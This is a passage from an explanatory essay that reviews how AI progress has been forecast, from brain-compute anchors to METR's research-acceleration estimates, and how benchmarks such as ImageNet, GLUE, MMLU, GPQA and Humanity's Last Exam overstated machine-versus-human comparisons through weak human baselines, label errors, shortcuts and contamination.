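where F is the speed at which the network runs, D is the number of examples it has to learn from, and H is the horizon, the time it has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. (The term "time horizon" now usually means the length of task an AI system can complete, a newer basis for forecasts.) Take F = 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and D = 10¹³, which are close to Cotra's figures. If one second is enough to judge each attempt, training takes 10²⁹ FLOP. If it takes a day, or about 10⁵ seconds, training takes 10³⁴, and if it takes a year, 3 × 10³⁶.

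Cotra then allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the compute needed would halve every two to three years. She knew that Hernandez and Brown had found a halving time of 16 months for image recognition, but thought progress would be slower on a task that nobody could yet practise. She also estimated how much compute a project could afford each year, given falling prices and growing budgets. As the blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Biological Anchors*, her estimates gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative.

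### Do brains tell us anything about computers?

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thought the approach was hopeless because the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power is needed at each level of knowledge. Forecasters had a graph of only the first. The computing power needed must fall as knowledge grows, but forecasters couldn't learn how fast by measuring the retina.

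Yudkowsky's best-known argument compares computing power to electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argued that they also use computation differently, and that comparing their computing power seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either would use it to think.

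Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that the anchors were meant to give a rough upper bound. He argued that if a project can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, either that will work or somebody will probably have found a cheaper way. He would have been interested in a forecast based on the brain's 20 watts if AI had improved steadily with the power it used and had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's wattage. He thought something like this was true of computation.

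Karnofsky's reply justifies using the anchors as a bound, but not the 2052 median. Cotra had considered treating her results as a bound but decided to present them as a rough central estimate, because other obstacles might cause delays. Yudkowsky's alternative also has problems. He suspected that the design behind GPT-3 would level off not far beyond that model, and that human-level AI would need methods nobody had yet invented. Developers have since added new kinds of training, but they still rely on large neural networks and a great deal of computation. He was right, though, that 2052 was probably too late.

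### When machines reached these speeds

Going by TOP500's results on the Linpack test, supercomputers passed most of the estimates long ago. (Linpack counts arithmetic and Moravec counted instructions, so the match is loose.)

| Operations per second | Whose estimate | First supercomputer | What AI could do that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Moravec in 1988 | Earth Simulator, 2002 | The first Roomba vacuumed floors |
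| 10¹⁴ | Moravec in 1998 | BlueGene/L, 2005 | Five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith | Roadrunner, 2008 | A Go program beat a professional who gave it a nine-stone head start |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil | K computer, 2011 | IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* |
| 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom, simplified neurons | Frontier, 2022 | ChatGPT was released |

The brain's estimated speed failed as a sign that human-level AI had arrived. In 2010, the year Moravec's 1988 book had pointed to, the fastest computer was more than ten times as fast as his estimate for the brain, but no machine could hold a sensible conversation.

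Moravec's 1998 forecast, however, was about $1,000 machines, and it came true. According to Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil now puts computing at half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. He gave a lower figure in an interview with Science Friday, 135 billion per dollar, but that is still 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, which exceeds Moravec's target. Kurzweil's own target for 2023 was 10¹⁶, which he missed by a factor of 20 even on the higher figure. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he lowered his estimate of the brain to 10¹⁴, which puts his forecast back on schedule.

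Language models arrived in the same decade, but they don't need the brain's speed. By the usual formula of two FLOP per active parameter per token, DeepSeek's V3 uses about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for each token. At 100 tokens a second, much faster than anyone can read, that is 7.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than a tenth of Moravec's figure. A $1,000 computer still can't hold the model, whose 671 billion parameters need hundreds of gigabytes of memory. V3 also can't do everything a brain does, such as see or control a body. But its low computing requirement fits Carlsmith's point about the bridge, and Yudkowsky's that the two kinds of system use computation differently.

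### Reasoning or luck

In 2010, human-level AI in the 2020s sounded absurd to most people, but it no longer does. Karnofsky was already defending Moravec in 2021, when he argued that even the 1988 forecast looked impressive beside the common view that human-level AI was nowhere near. Kurzweil defends himself similarly. He told Science Friday that he did better "because I have a graph", while experts at a Stanford conference had expected to wait about a hundred years on average.

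Moravec deserves some of the credit. He mainly claimed that AI improves when researchers get faster computers, and that thirty years of poor results proved little because the machines had been so slow. The scaling laws of 2020 and the progress since then support him. He also expected developers to train systems on large datasets, using factory computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's, and then copy the results into every robot. A computer 1,000 times as fast as his brain estimate would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, almost exactly what DeepSeek used to train V3. The close match is a coincidence, since he offered the 1,000 only as a "maybe", but he did foresee that training and use would need different amounts of computing.

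Luck played a larger part in the dates themselves. Moravec and Kurzweil both predicted the 2020s, although their estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of 100. They agreed only because Kurzweil also expected faster progress in hardware, and he was wrong about that. Moravec had earlier used similar reasoning to predict 1986 and then 2010, and someone who keeps moving a forecast later will eventually be about right. If speed doubles every 18 months, an error of a factor of 100 in either direction would have moved his last date to 2014 or 2034. His method could support a forecast of "within a few decades", which was bold and useful in 1998, but not a particular decade.

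In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil also wrongly expected the software's design to come largely from working out how the brain works. Developers instead trained general-purpose networks on huge amounts of text, without needing to understand the brain first.

Yudkowsky suggested another test. If matching a brain's computing power were nearly enough to match its abilities, the supercomputers of 1988 should already have had the vision and agility of a spider, but they didn't. Computing power was necessary, but researchers also had to find a method that could use it, and Moravec had no way to predict when they would.

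### Why Cotra's forecast was late

Scott Alexander returned to Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026. He thinks it was right about most of the points its critics attacked. Progress came mainly from more computation, and it was fairly smooth. Cotra's forecasts of how fast prices would fall and budgets would grow were also close.

Cotra's largest error was in forecasting algorithmic progress. Alexander relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's assumptions with later data. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Crox's estimate from the data was 3 times. Because of this and a smaller error about hardware, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. A 10¹²-fold increase, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and the middle of Cotra's anchors, takes 22 years at the slower rate and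 12 at the faster one.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model, and had based the estimate mainly on one paper about image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, criticised her in 2022 for using single values where she should have used ranges. With a range for algorithmic progress, the model would have assigned earlier dates a higher probability.

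The brain estimates had little effect on the forecast. Alexander reports that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the forecast hardly changes if one keeps only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. The debate over worms and genomes was therefore mostly about parts of the model that barely moved the median, while an assumption that got much less attention shifted it by many years.

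Crox put the newer growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also accounts for AI speeding up AI research, and got a forecast of 2030 instead of 2043. Alexander notes that this matches what people in the field now expect, but the match is limited support because it compares one forecast with another. He says it is still hard to tell whether the anchors worked or Cotra was lucky.

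Cotra now works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and bases her forecasts on measurements of AI itself. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses her colleagues' investigation of the AI company Anthropic. They found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, according to an internal index that combines many tests. They also concluded that AI's contribution to the research was probably most of the reason the faster pace had continued.

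From this, Cotra estimates how much AI must be helping the researchers. Part of a model's improvement comes from more computing power, so for overall progress to double, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises this to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12. If the acceleration leads to further acceleration, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year.

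This calculation starts from what AI systems have done and doesn't depend on the brain. That is an improvement on scaling up a retina, but the calculation still has a weak step, as Moravec's did. It assumes that labour and experiments have equal weight, and a different weighting would change the tenfold figure considerably. Outsiders also can't fully check the starting point, because the public version of the investigation leaves out most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative.

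## ImageNet and GLUE, where machines passed the human score

Cotra's newer forecasts start from tests of AI systems, and most such tests follow a method that became standard in the 2010s. Organisers collect a fixed set of examples with known answers, publish part of it for training and hide the answers to the rest. Each team runs its system on the remaining examples and uploads the results to a server, which marks them. A public leaderboard ranks the teams. Usually some people also take the test to provide a human baseline.

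These tests seemed sounder than conversation or games. A program marked the answers, so a system could not raise its score by charming a judge or excusing its mistakes. The correct answers were hidden, which made them hard to memorise. The systems also had to handle ordinary photographs and sentences, whereas chess programs could rely on exact rules. The tests were large enough that luck had little effect on the scores.

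The best-known examples were ImageNet for pictures and GLUE for language. Machines passed the human score on ImageNet in 2015 and on GLUE in 2019.

### One annotator's 5.1%

The ImageNet challenge began in 2010. Its organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, describe it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). They collected photographs from Flickr and search engines, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to confirm what each photo showed. Teams received about 1.2 million labelled images in 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog.

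Each image had one official label, although many showed several objects, so a system could give five answers per image. Its top-5 error was the share of images for which none of the five matched the label. The winners' errors fell quickly:

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |

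The 2015 figure comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). AlexNet was a large neural network, and by 2014 all the top teams used networks of the same general kind. The winning error rate fell to 2.25% in 2017, and the organisers then retired this part of the contest.

To measure human performance, Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of categories, with 13 example pictures for each. One annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 at about one a minute and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same images wrong. Another annotator practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

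The 5.1% error rate that people later quoted as human performance was one person's score. Sampling error alone gives it a range of about 4.0% to 6.2%. On the 204 images that both annotators labelled, at least one of them was right 97.6% of the time, so a team of two would have had an error rate of 2.4%.

Many of the first annotator's mistakes also had little to do with eyesight. About 37% of the annotator's mistakes came from fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, and 24% from not realising that the right category was on the list. By contrast, about a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, which caused none of the annotator's errors.

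In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported the first published result better than the human error rate of 5.1% on ImageNet. It warned that this did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

### A second test set

By then, teams had been tuning their systems on the same images for years, and might have adapted to quirks of that collection. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by recreating the test set with new images. They took photographs from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same task as before. They then chose ten images for each category, or 10,000 in all.

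Every model did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. (These are top-1 scores, which allow a single answer.) The best model on the original images fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model with 70% accuracy on the original images would get about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model with 80% would get 68.6%, so a 10-point gain on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 11 points on the new one. Newer models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, though they should have lost more if the field's progress had come from adapting to the old images.

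Recht's team suspected that the new images were harder. Workers had picked the images that matched a category from grids of 48 candidates, and the team had selected images that workers picked about as often as the originals. When the team instead used the ten most frequently picked candidates in each category, models scored 2 points higher than on the original test. Scores therefore varied by 14 points between sets of correctly labelled photographs from the same source, about as much as they varied among all the networks since AlexNet. The best model's top-5 error also rose from about 4% on the original images, below the human annotator's 5.1%, to about 10% on the new set matched to them, about twice the annotator's rate.

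In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a reason why the new images were harder. Only about ten workers had judged each candidate, so some poor images got high ratings by luck. The researchers compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time, which look biased but are still fair. When 40 workers judged each image, they picked the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. After the researchers corrected for the bias from these lucky ratings, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

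Yet trained people had no trouble with the new images. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, gave five people much more practice than the original annotators had, and a system for looking up categories. They also marked an answer correct if it named anything in the image that belonged to one of the 1,000 categories. These are the results:

| | Original images | New images |
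|---|---|---|
| Best of the five people | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| Worst of the five people | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% |

All five people's scores changed by less than a point, while the models' scores fell by 5 to 8 points. On the 590 object categories, which exclude animals, the best person scored over 99% on both sets, while the best model scored 95% on the first and 89% on the second.

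All five annotators co-wrote the paper. Three had also helped to write the new answer key, but they then stayed away from the images for six months, and one of the other two got the highest score on the original images. Shankar and colleagues found that the annotators scored 3 to 9 points higher than the models of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared. Against this better human baseline, machines had not passed people in 2015, and in 2020 the best models were only about level with the best person.

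### Wrong labels

The original labels were another problem. Russakovsky's team had found 5 wrong labels among 1,500 images, or 0.3%. Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels and scored the original ones against them, just as they scored models' predictions. Some recent models scored higher than the original labels did. Gains on the original labels also predicted gains on the new ones less well than before, although the two were still correlated.

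In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) checked all 50,000 images in the validation set, which most researchers use for testing because its labels are public. They judged about 12% of the labels wrong. Nearly a third of the wrongly labelled images (3.8% of the whole set) showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories, and the others showed something from a different category. About a third of all the images needed more than one label. The annotators were not wildlife experts, and suggestions from AI models may have influenced them, so the exact figures are debatable.

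Of the 48,114 images that show at least one of the categories, 4,150 have a wrong label, so a system that always answered correctly would match the official labels at most 91.4% of the time. EVA-02, a specialised image model, matched them 91.3% of the time, even though it got about 3% of the correctly labelled images wrong. It could do this only by repeating some of the labelling mistakes. Volkov's breakdown implies that it gave the wrong official label for at least 1,370 images, about a third of those mislabelled. EVA-02 could have done this without seeing the test labels, since the training images were labelled by the same process and presumably contain similar mistakes, such as the same confusion between two species of snake.

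Better models also make mistakes that are harder to judge. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes a review of the remaining errors of several top models. The reviewers concluded that nearly half were not errors, but that 40% were obviously wrong.

Building a harder test from the images that models fail can make the labelling problem worse, because models also "fail" on mislabelled images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a test built this way, have a wrong label.

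### The cat with elephant skin

Even if every label were correct, a network could get the right answers in an unexpected way. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combined the shape of one kind of object with the surface of another. One shows the outline of a cat covered in elephant skin. A person sees a cat, but ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, followed by a lemur and a black swan.

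Researchers summarise such tests as

shape bias = S / (S + T)

where S is the number of pictures for which the model names the shape and T the number for which it names the texture. ResNet-50 chooses texture in 70–80% of cases, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), so its shape bias is only 0.2 to 0.3.

In ordinary photographs, elephant skin nearly always appears on an elephant, so texture is a good shortcut for recognizing one, and the ImageNet score did not show that the network was using it. The network could also learn shapes, and it relied on them much more when Geirhos and colleagues trained the same design on images with altered textures.

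Shape bias is itself a flawed measure. It ignores every picture for which the model names neither category, so a model that names 30 shapes and 10 textures in 1,000 pictures gets a fairly high score of 0.75. *Visual Anagrams* also found that removing the misleading texture from only the background raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as special training had. That shouldn't happen if the score measured only how well a network represents shape.

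### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, released in 2018, applied the shared-test method to language. It averages scores from nine tasks, such as judging whether a review is favourable or whether two sentences mean the same thing. *SuperGLUE* (2019) reports GLUE scores of 63.7 for the strongest baseline without broader training on text, 72.8 for OpenAI's first GPT model and 80.2 for Google's BERT. Nangia and Bowman estimated human performance in *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), at 87.1 according to Microsoft. On 6 June 2019, a little over a year after GLUE's release, a Microsoft system scored 87.6.

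Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) had already prepared SuperGLUE as a harder replacement for GLUE. Both include a version of the Winograd schemas. When SuperGLUE came out, the best model was nearly 20 points below the human score of 89.8, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*. Systems from Microsoft and Google passed that score by January 2021, less than two years later.

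The human scores were again weaker than they looked, but for a different reason. ImageNet's came from a single well-practised person, while SuperGLUE's came mostly from paid online workers who had seen 30 practice examples per task. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) considers the SuperGLUE baselines unreliable. One reading task had four annotators. For another task, which asks whether one text follows from another, workers could qualify with 65% accuracy, when guessing would get about 50%. Developers could train their models on the full training set for each task.

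### Answering without reading the question

Researchers had found a more basic problem with natural language inference before machines passed either human score. In this task, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true if the premise is (entailment), can't be true (contradiction), or might be true or false (neutral). GLUE's version uses a dataset called MNLI.

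To build such datasets, organisers show workers a premise and ask them to write a hypothesis of each kind. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on the dock, the neutral one is that the woman is selling the sticks to support her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking any money for them.

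The wording of a hypothesis often hints at the right answer. Writers can easily make a contradiction by adding "not" or a neutral sentence by adding a purpose, and an entailed sentence is often just vaguer than the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple program, which counts words and pairs of words, on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right answer for about 67% of an older dataset, SNLI, and 53% of MNLI, where guessing would get about a third. The program never saw the premises, so its score above chance can't reflect skill at inference.

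A system that reads both sentences can take other shortcuts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models assumed entailment whenever the hypothesis reused the premise's words. This usually works on MNLI. They built a test called HANS in which it often fails, using pairs like this one, which appears in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025):

- **Premise:** The judge and the president advised the scientist.
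- **Hypothesis:** The scientist advised the judge.

Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, but the scientist received the advice and may never have given any. A system that looks only at shared words will wrongly answer "entailment". The same system would be right if the hypothesis were "The judge advised the scientist". Half the pairs in HANS are entailments, so always answering "entailment" scores 50%.

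McCoy and colleagues found that BERT did very poorly on HANS. *UNMASK* (2026) repeated the measurement and got 84.6% on MNLI but 52.4% on HANS. On the pairs where shared words point to the wrong answer, BERT was right 9.5% of the time (with a wide margin of error). *UNMASK* also reports that training BERT to rely less on shortcuts raised its accuracy on those pairs to 54.3%, while its MNLI score fell slightly, to 83.7%. Choosing between the two versions by MNLI score would therefore have favored the one that relied more on shortcuts.

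### Progress among machines, comparison with people

Still, many of the gains were real, and neither test was useless in the way that counting operations per second was. The ranking of image models held on new photographs. Recht and colleagues also cite work by Simon Kornblith and others, who retrained ImageNet models on other image collections and found that those with higher ImageNet scores usually did better there too. Google was using BERT in its search engine by the end of 2019.

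But a test can rank machines correctly and still mislead about how they compare with people. The image models had similar designs and learned from the same images. If they all used similar shortcuts, their scores would fall by about the same amount on new images, and their ranking would stay the same. People don't depend on those shortcuts, so their scores hardly fell. Sühr and colleagues raised this problem when they argued that equal scores need not mean equal amounts of a trait. Machines did score above the human level on particular images and labels, and against particular annotators, but they could not see or understand language better than people at the time.

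Later models do better on several of these stress tests, but not all. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard vision models still favour texture, but that models trained with the help of language rely much more on shape. Volkov and colleagues found that EfficientNetV2, a conventional image model, scored 9.8 points lower on toys, drawings and other imitations of objects than on single-label images overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored only 2.3 points lower.

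In language, researchers created a test called ANLI by having people write hypotheses to fool a model, then repeating this against stronger models. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 56.1% on it and GPT-4o 71.4%, but the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 57.7%. The paper also reports results on MNLI questions with every noun deleted, which should make many of them impossible to answer, though some may still have a fair answer. RoBERTa kept 72% of its margin above chance, GPT-4o 56% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49%, so the newer models seem to depend less on leftover clues. But on RTE, a smaller inference dataset, RoBERTa kept only 19% and GPT-4o 48%.

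Some designers now look for shortcuts before they release a test. For *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference test about Southeast Asian cultures, they tried a rule based only on how many words the two sentences share. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 57% on the unfiltered questions and 40% on the hard set that remained after filtering.

Some recent general-purpose models also score lower than older systems on these tests. GPT-5.4 matches ImageNet's original labels 72.5% of the time, compared with 78.3% for ResNet-152, a network from 2015. On MNLI, GPT-4o scores 81.5% and BERT scores 84.6%. The older systems were trained on thousands of examples from the dataset they were tested on, so they could learn its patterns, including its mistakes. When Volkov's corrected labels replace the originals, GPT-5.4 gains 5 points, while EVA-02 gains almost nothing.

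## Exam questions, from MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

GLUE and SuperGLUE consisted of tasks that researchers had devised for machines. Many later tests instead used exam questions like those people face at university or when entering a profession. Exams seemed a valid measure because society already uses them to help decide who may practise law or medicine.

As with other mental tests, a person's exam score is usually evidence of more than the exam covers. Few candidates could memorise enough likely answers to pass a bar exam without learning a good deal of law. The exam is also only one of several checks on people who have had years of training. Most American states require lawyers to have a law degree, and new doctors have to treat patients under supervision.

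A language model is trained on far more text than any student reads, including textbooks and old exam papers, and can reproduce much of it. It may therefore answer a question correctly without having the skill that a correct answer usually indicates in a student. In 2020, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 could state the rule for the order of operations in arithmetic but did not always follow it when calculating.

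### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The claim spread widely, but OpenAI gave no source for the percentile. Martínez (2024) tried to find its source in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*.

The organisation that writes the Uniform Bar Exam does not publish percentiles, so people rely on old charts from Illinois. On the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 out of 400 is at the 90th percentile, and GPT-4 had scored 298. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Martínez compared GPT-4 with other groups:

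| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and GPT-4 beat 62% of first-time candidates on the whole exam. Among the 69% who passed, it therefore beat (62 − 31) / 69, or 45%. The paper's abstract gives 48%. The same score puts GPT-4 in the top tenth of one group of candidates and slightly below the middle of first-time candidates who passed.

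The essays count for half the marks, and GPT-4's essay score is also less certain. The lawyers who marked its essays had no official marking guide and reported no training in grading bar exams. They compared its answers with sample answers from Maryland, but the marks those samples received are unknown. The multiple-choice result held up better. When Martínez repeated that part, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, compared with 75.7% originally. However, it got 70.9% when the prompt was a bare instruction and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples. That difference would move it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time candidates on that part.

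The researchers who ran the original simulation rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The dispute is about GPT-4's percentile, and its pass is fairly safe. It scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, and Martínez accepts that the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong to change the result. GPT-4 also improved greatly on GPT-3.5, rising from about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 62nd.

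Passing the bar exam still meant less for GPT-4 than for a person. Martínez points out that people take the exam without books, while a model trained on a huge amount of text in effect takes it with the books open. The exam also covers general principles instead of any particular state's law, and its multiple-choice questions are unlike a lawyer's daily work. The essays are closer to that work, and GPT-4 did worse on them than most people who passed. Its result was therefore weak evidence that it could do a lawyer's job, though it was good evidence that it knew a lot of law.

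### MMLU

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues put together a much broader exam in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), usually called MMLU. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, of which 14,079 are in the test set. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for medical licensing and graduate admissions exams. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. In an example from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the test-taker has to pick the true statement about bromine under standard conditions, which is that it is a red-brown volatile liquid.

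Most models in 2020 scored close to chance on MMLU. The largest version of GPT-3 got 43.9% overall, with 69% on US foreign policy but only 26% on college chemistry. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, and later models passed 90%.

Paid online workers scored 34.5% on MMLU. Hendrycks's team estimated that experts would score 89.8%, but no group of experts had taken the whole test. The team based its estimate on the 95th percentile of human test-takers for exams that published those scores, and made an educated guess for the others.

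MMLU also contained many mistakes. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues rechecked 100 questions from each subject and released the results as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer in the key, unclear wording or more than one correct choice. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked had an error. A perfect system that lost the mark on every faulty question would score about 93.5%. The true maximum is somewhat higher, because a system can still give the expected answer to an unclear question, but models scoring above 90% had little room left to improve.

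A successor, MMLU-Pro, has 12,000 questions with ten choices each, which lowers the guessing score to about 10%. By October 2026, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of how it tests AI models, listed MMLU-Pro among the company's legacy tests.

### New problems for an old test

MMLU's questions came from public web pages, so many of them were probably in models' training data, some with the answers. Outsiders can seldom inspect that data, but they can write a new test that closely resembles the old one and compare the scores, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet.

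Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, did this in 2024 for the school-maths benchmark GSM8K. They had people write 1,205 new problems without help from AI, and matched these to the old ones in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people could solve them. People shown four old problems and one new one rarely did better than chance at picking out the new one. The researchers called the new test GSM1k and kept it private so that it would not leak too.

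Some models scored lower on the new problems, by up to 13 percentage points in the first version of the study and up to 8 in the final one. Models in the Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at almost every size. The leading models of the time, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or none. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions word for word tended to have larger drops, though the relationship was loose.

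Contamination had therefore inflated some GSM8K scores, but it did not explain the progress of the best models. Even the models whose scores dropped most could still solve many problems they had never seen. The result covers only one kind of question, and contamination has also affected coding tests. Still, the result makes pure memorisation an unlikely explanation for the rise in exam scores.

### GPQA Diamond

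In 2023 David Rein and colleagues tried to write an exam, GPQA, that people could not pass by searching the web. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had or were studying for a doctorate. Other specialists in a question's field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could use the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. GPT-4 scored about 39%.

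Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that Artificial Analysis describes as the most challenging. Rein's team selected questions that both expert checkers had answered correctly and most non-experts had missed, so experts' 65% score on the wider set probably understates how well they would do on Diamond. OpenAI recruited its own experts, who scored about 70%. Its reasoning model o1 beat them with about 77% in September 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 91.9% in November 2025.

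GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so it can no longer separate the leading models. Sampling error alone puts a range of about 88% to 96% around a score of 92%. In May, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated". An earlier version of Artificial Analysis' index included GPQA Diamond, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, but by October the company listed it as a legacy test.

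### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the most ambitious replacement for MMLU, came out in January 2025. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe how nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries wrote the exam's 2,500 questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best. One asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, about three-quarters of the questions need a short exact answer, and 14% include an image.

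Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam first had to try each question on several leading models. A question with an exact answer was accepted only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could be accepted even if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions had passed this test, and human reviewers reduced these to the final set.

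This filter made low scores almost inevitable at first. GPT-4o got 2.7% and o1 got 8.0%, but both were among the models used to select the questions, so their scores were weak evidence of how far machines were from human experts. GPT-5, which was not used in the selection, got 25.3%.

As with ImageNet-Hard, the filter was also more likely to pass questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answered them correctly would be marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had involved a wrong key and all of these had passed the filter, they would have made up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 27%. Reviewers could have caught these errors, but the organisers did not expect them to check every solution fully.

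In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, used human reviewers and AI to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The exam's organisers ran their own audits and reported a lower figure, estimating that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across the public exam. For a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, they found about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count against an answer. They argued that one reviewer can easily miss an old paper that supports the answer, and that some questions rest on contributors' own laboratory experience. This is a fair defence of particular answers, but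 it is less reassuring about the exam as a whole, because an answer that other experts can't confirm is a poor basis for marking a model wrong.

A larger review followed in February 2026. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score. These are results on the text-only questions, before and after the revisions:

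| Model | Original exam | Revised exam |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
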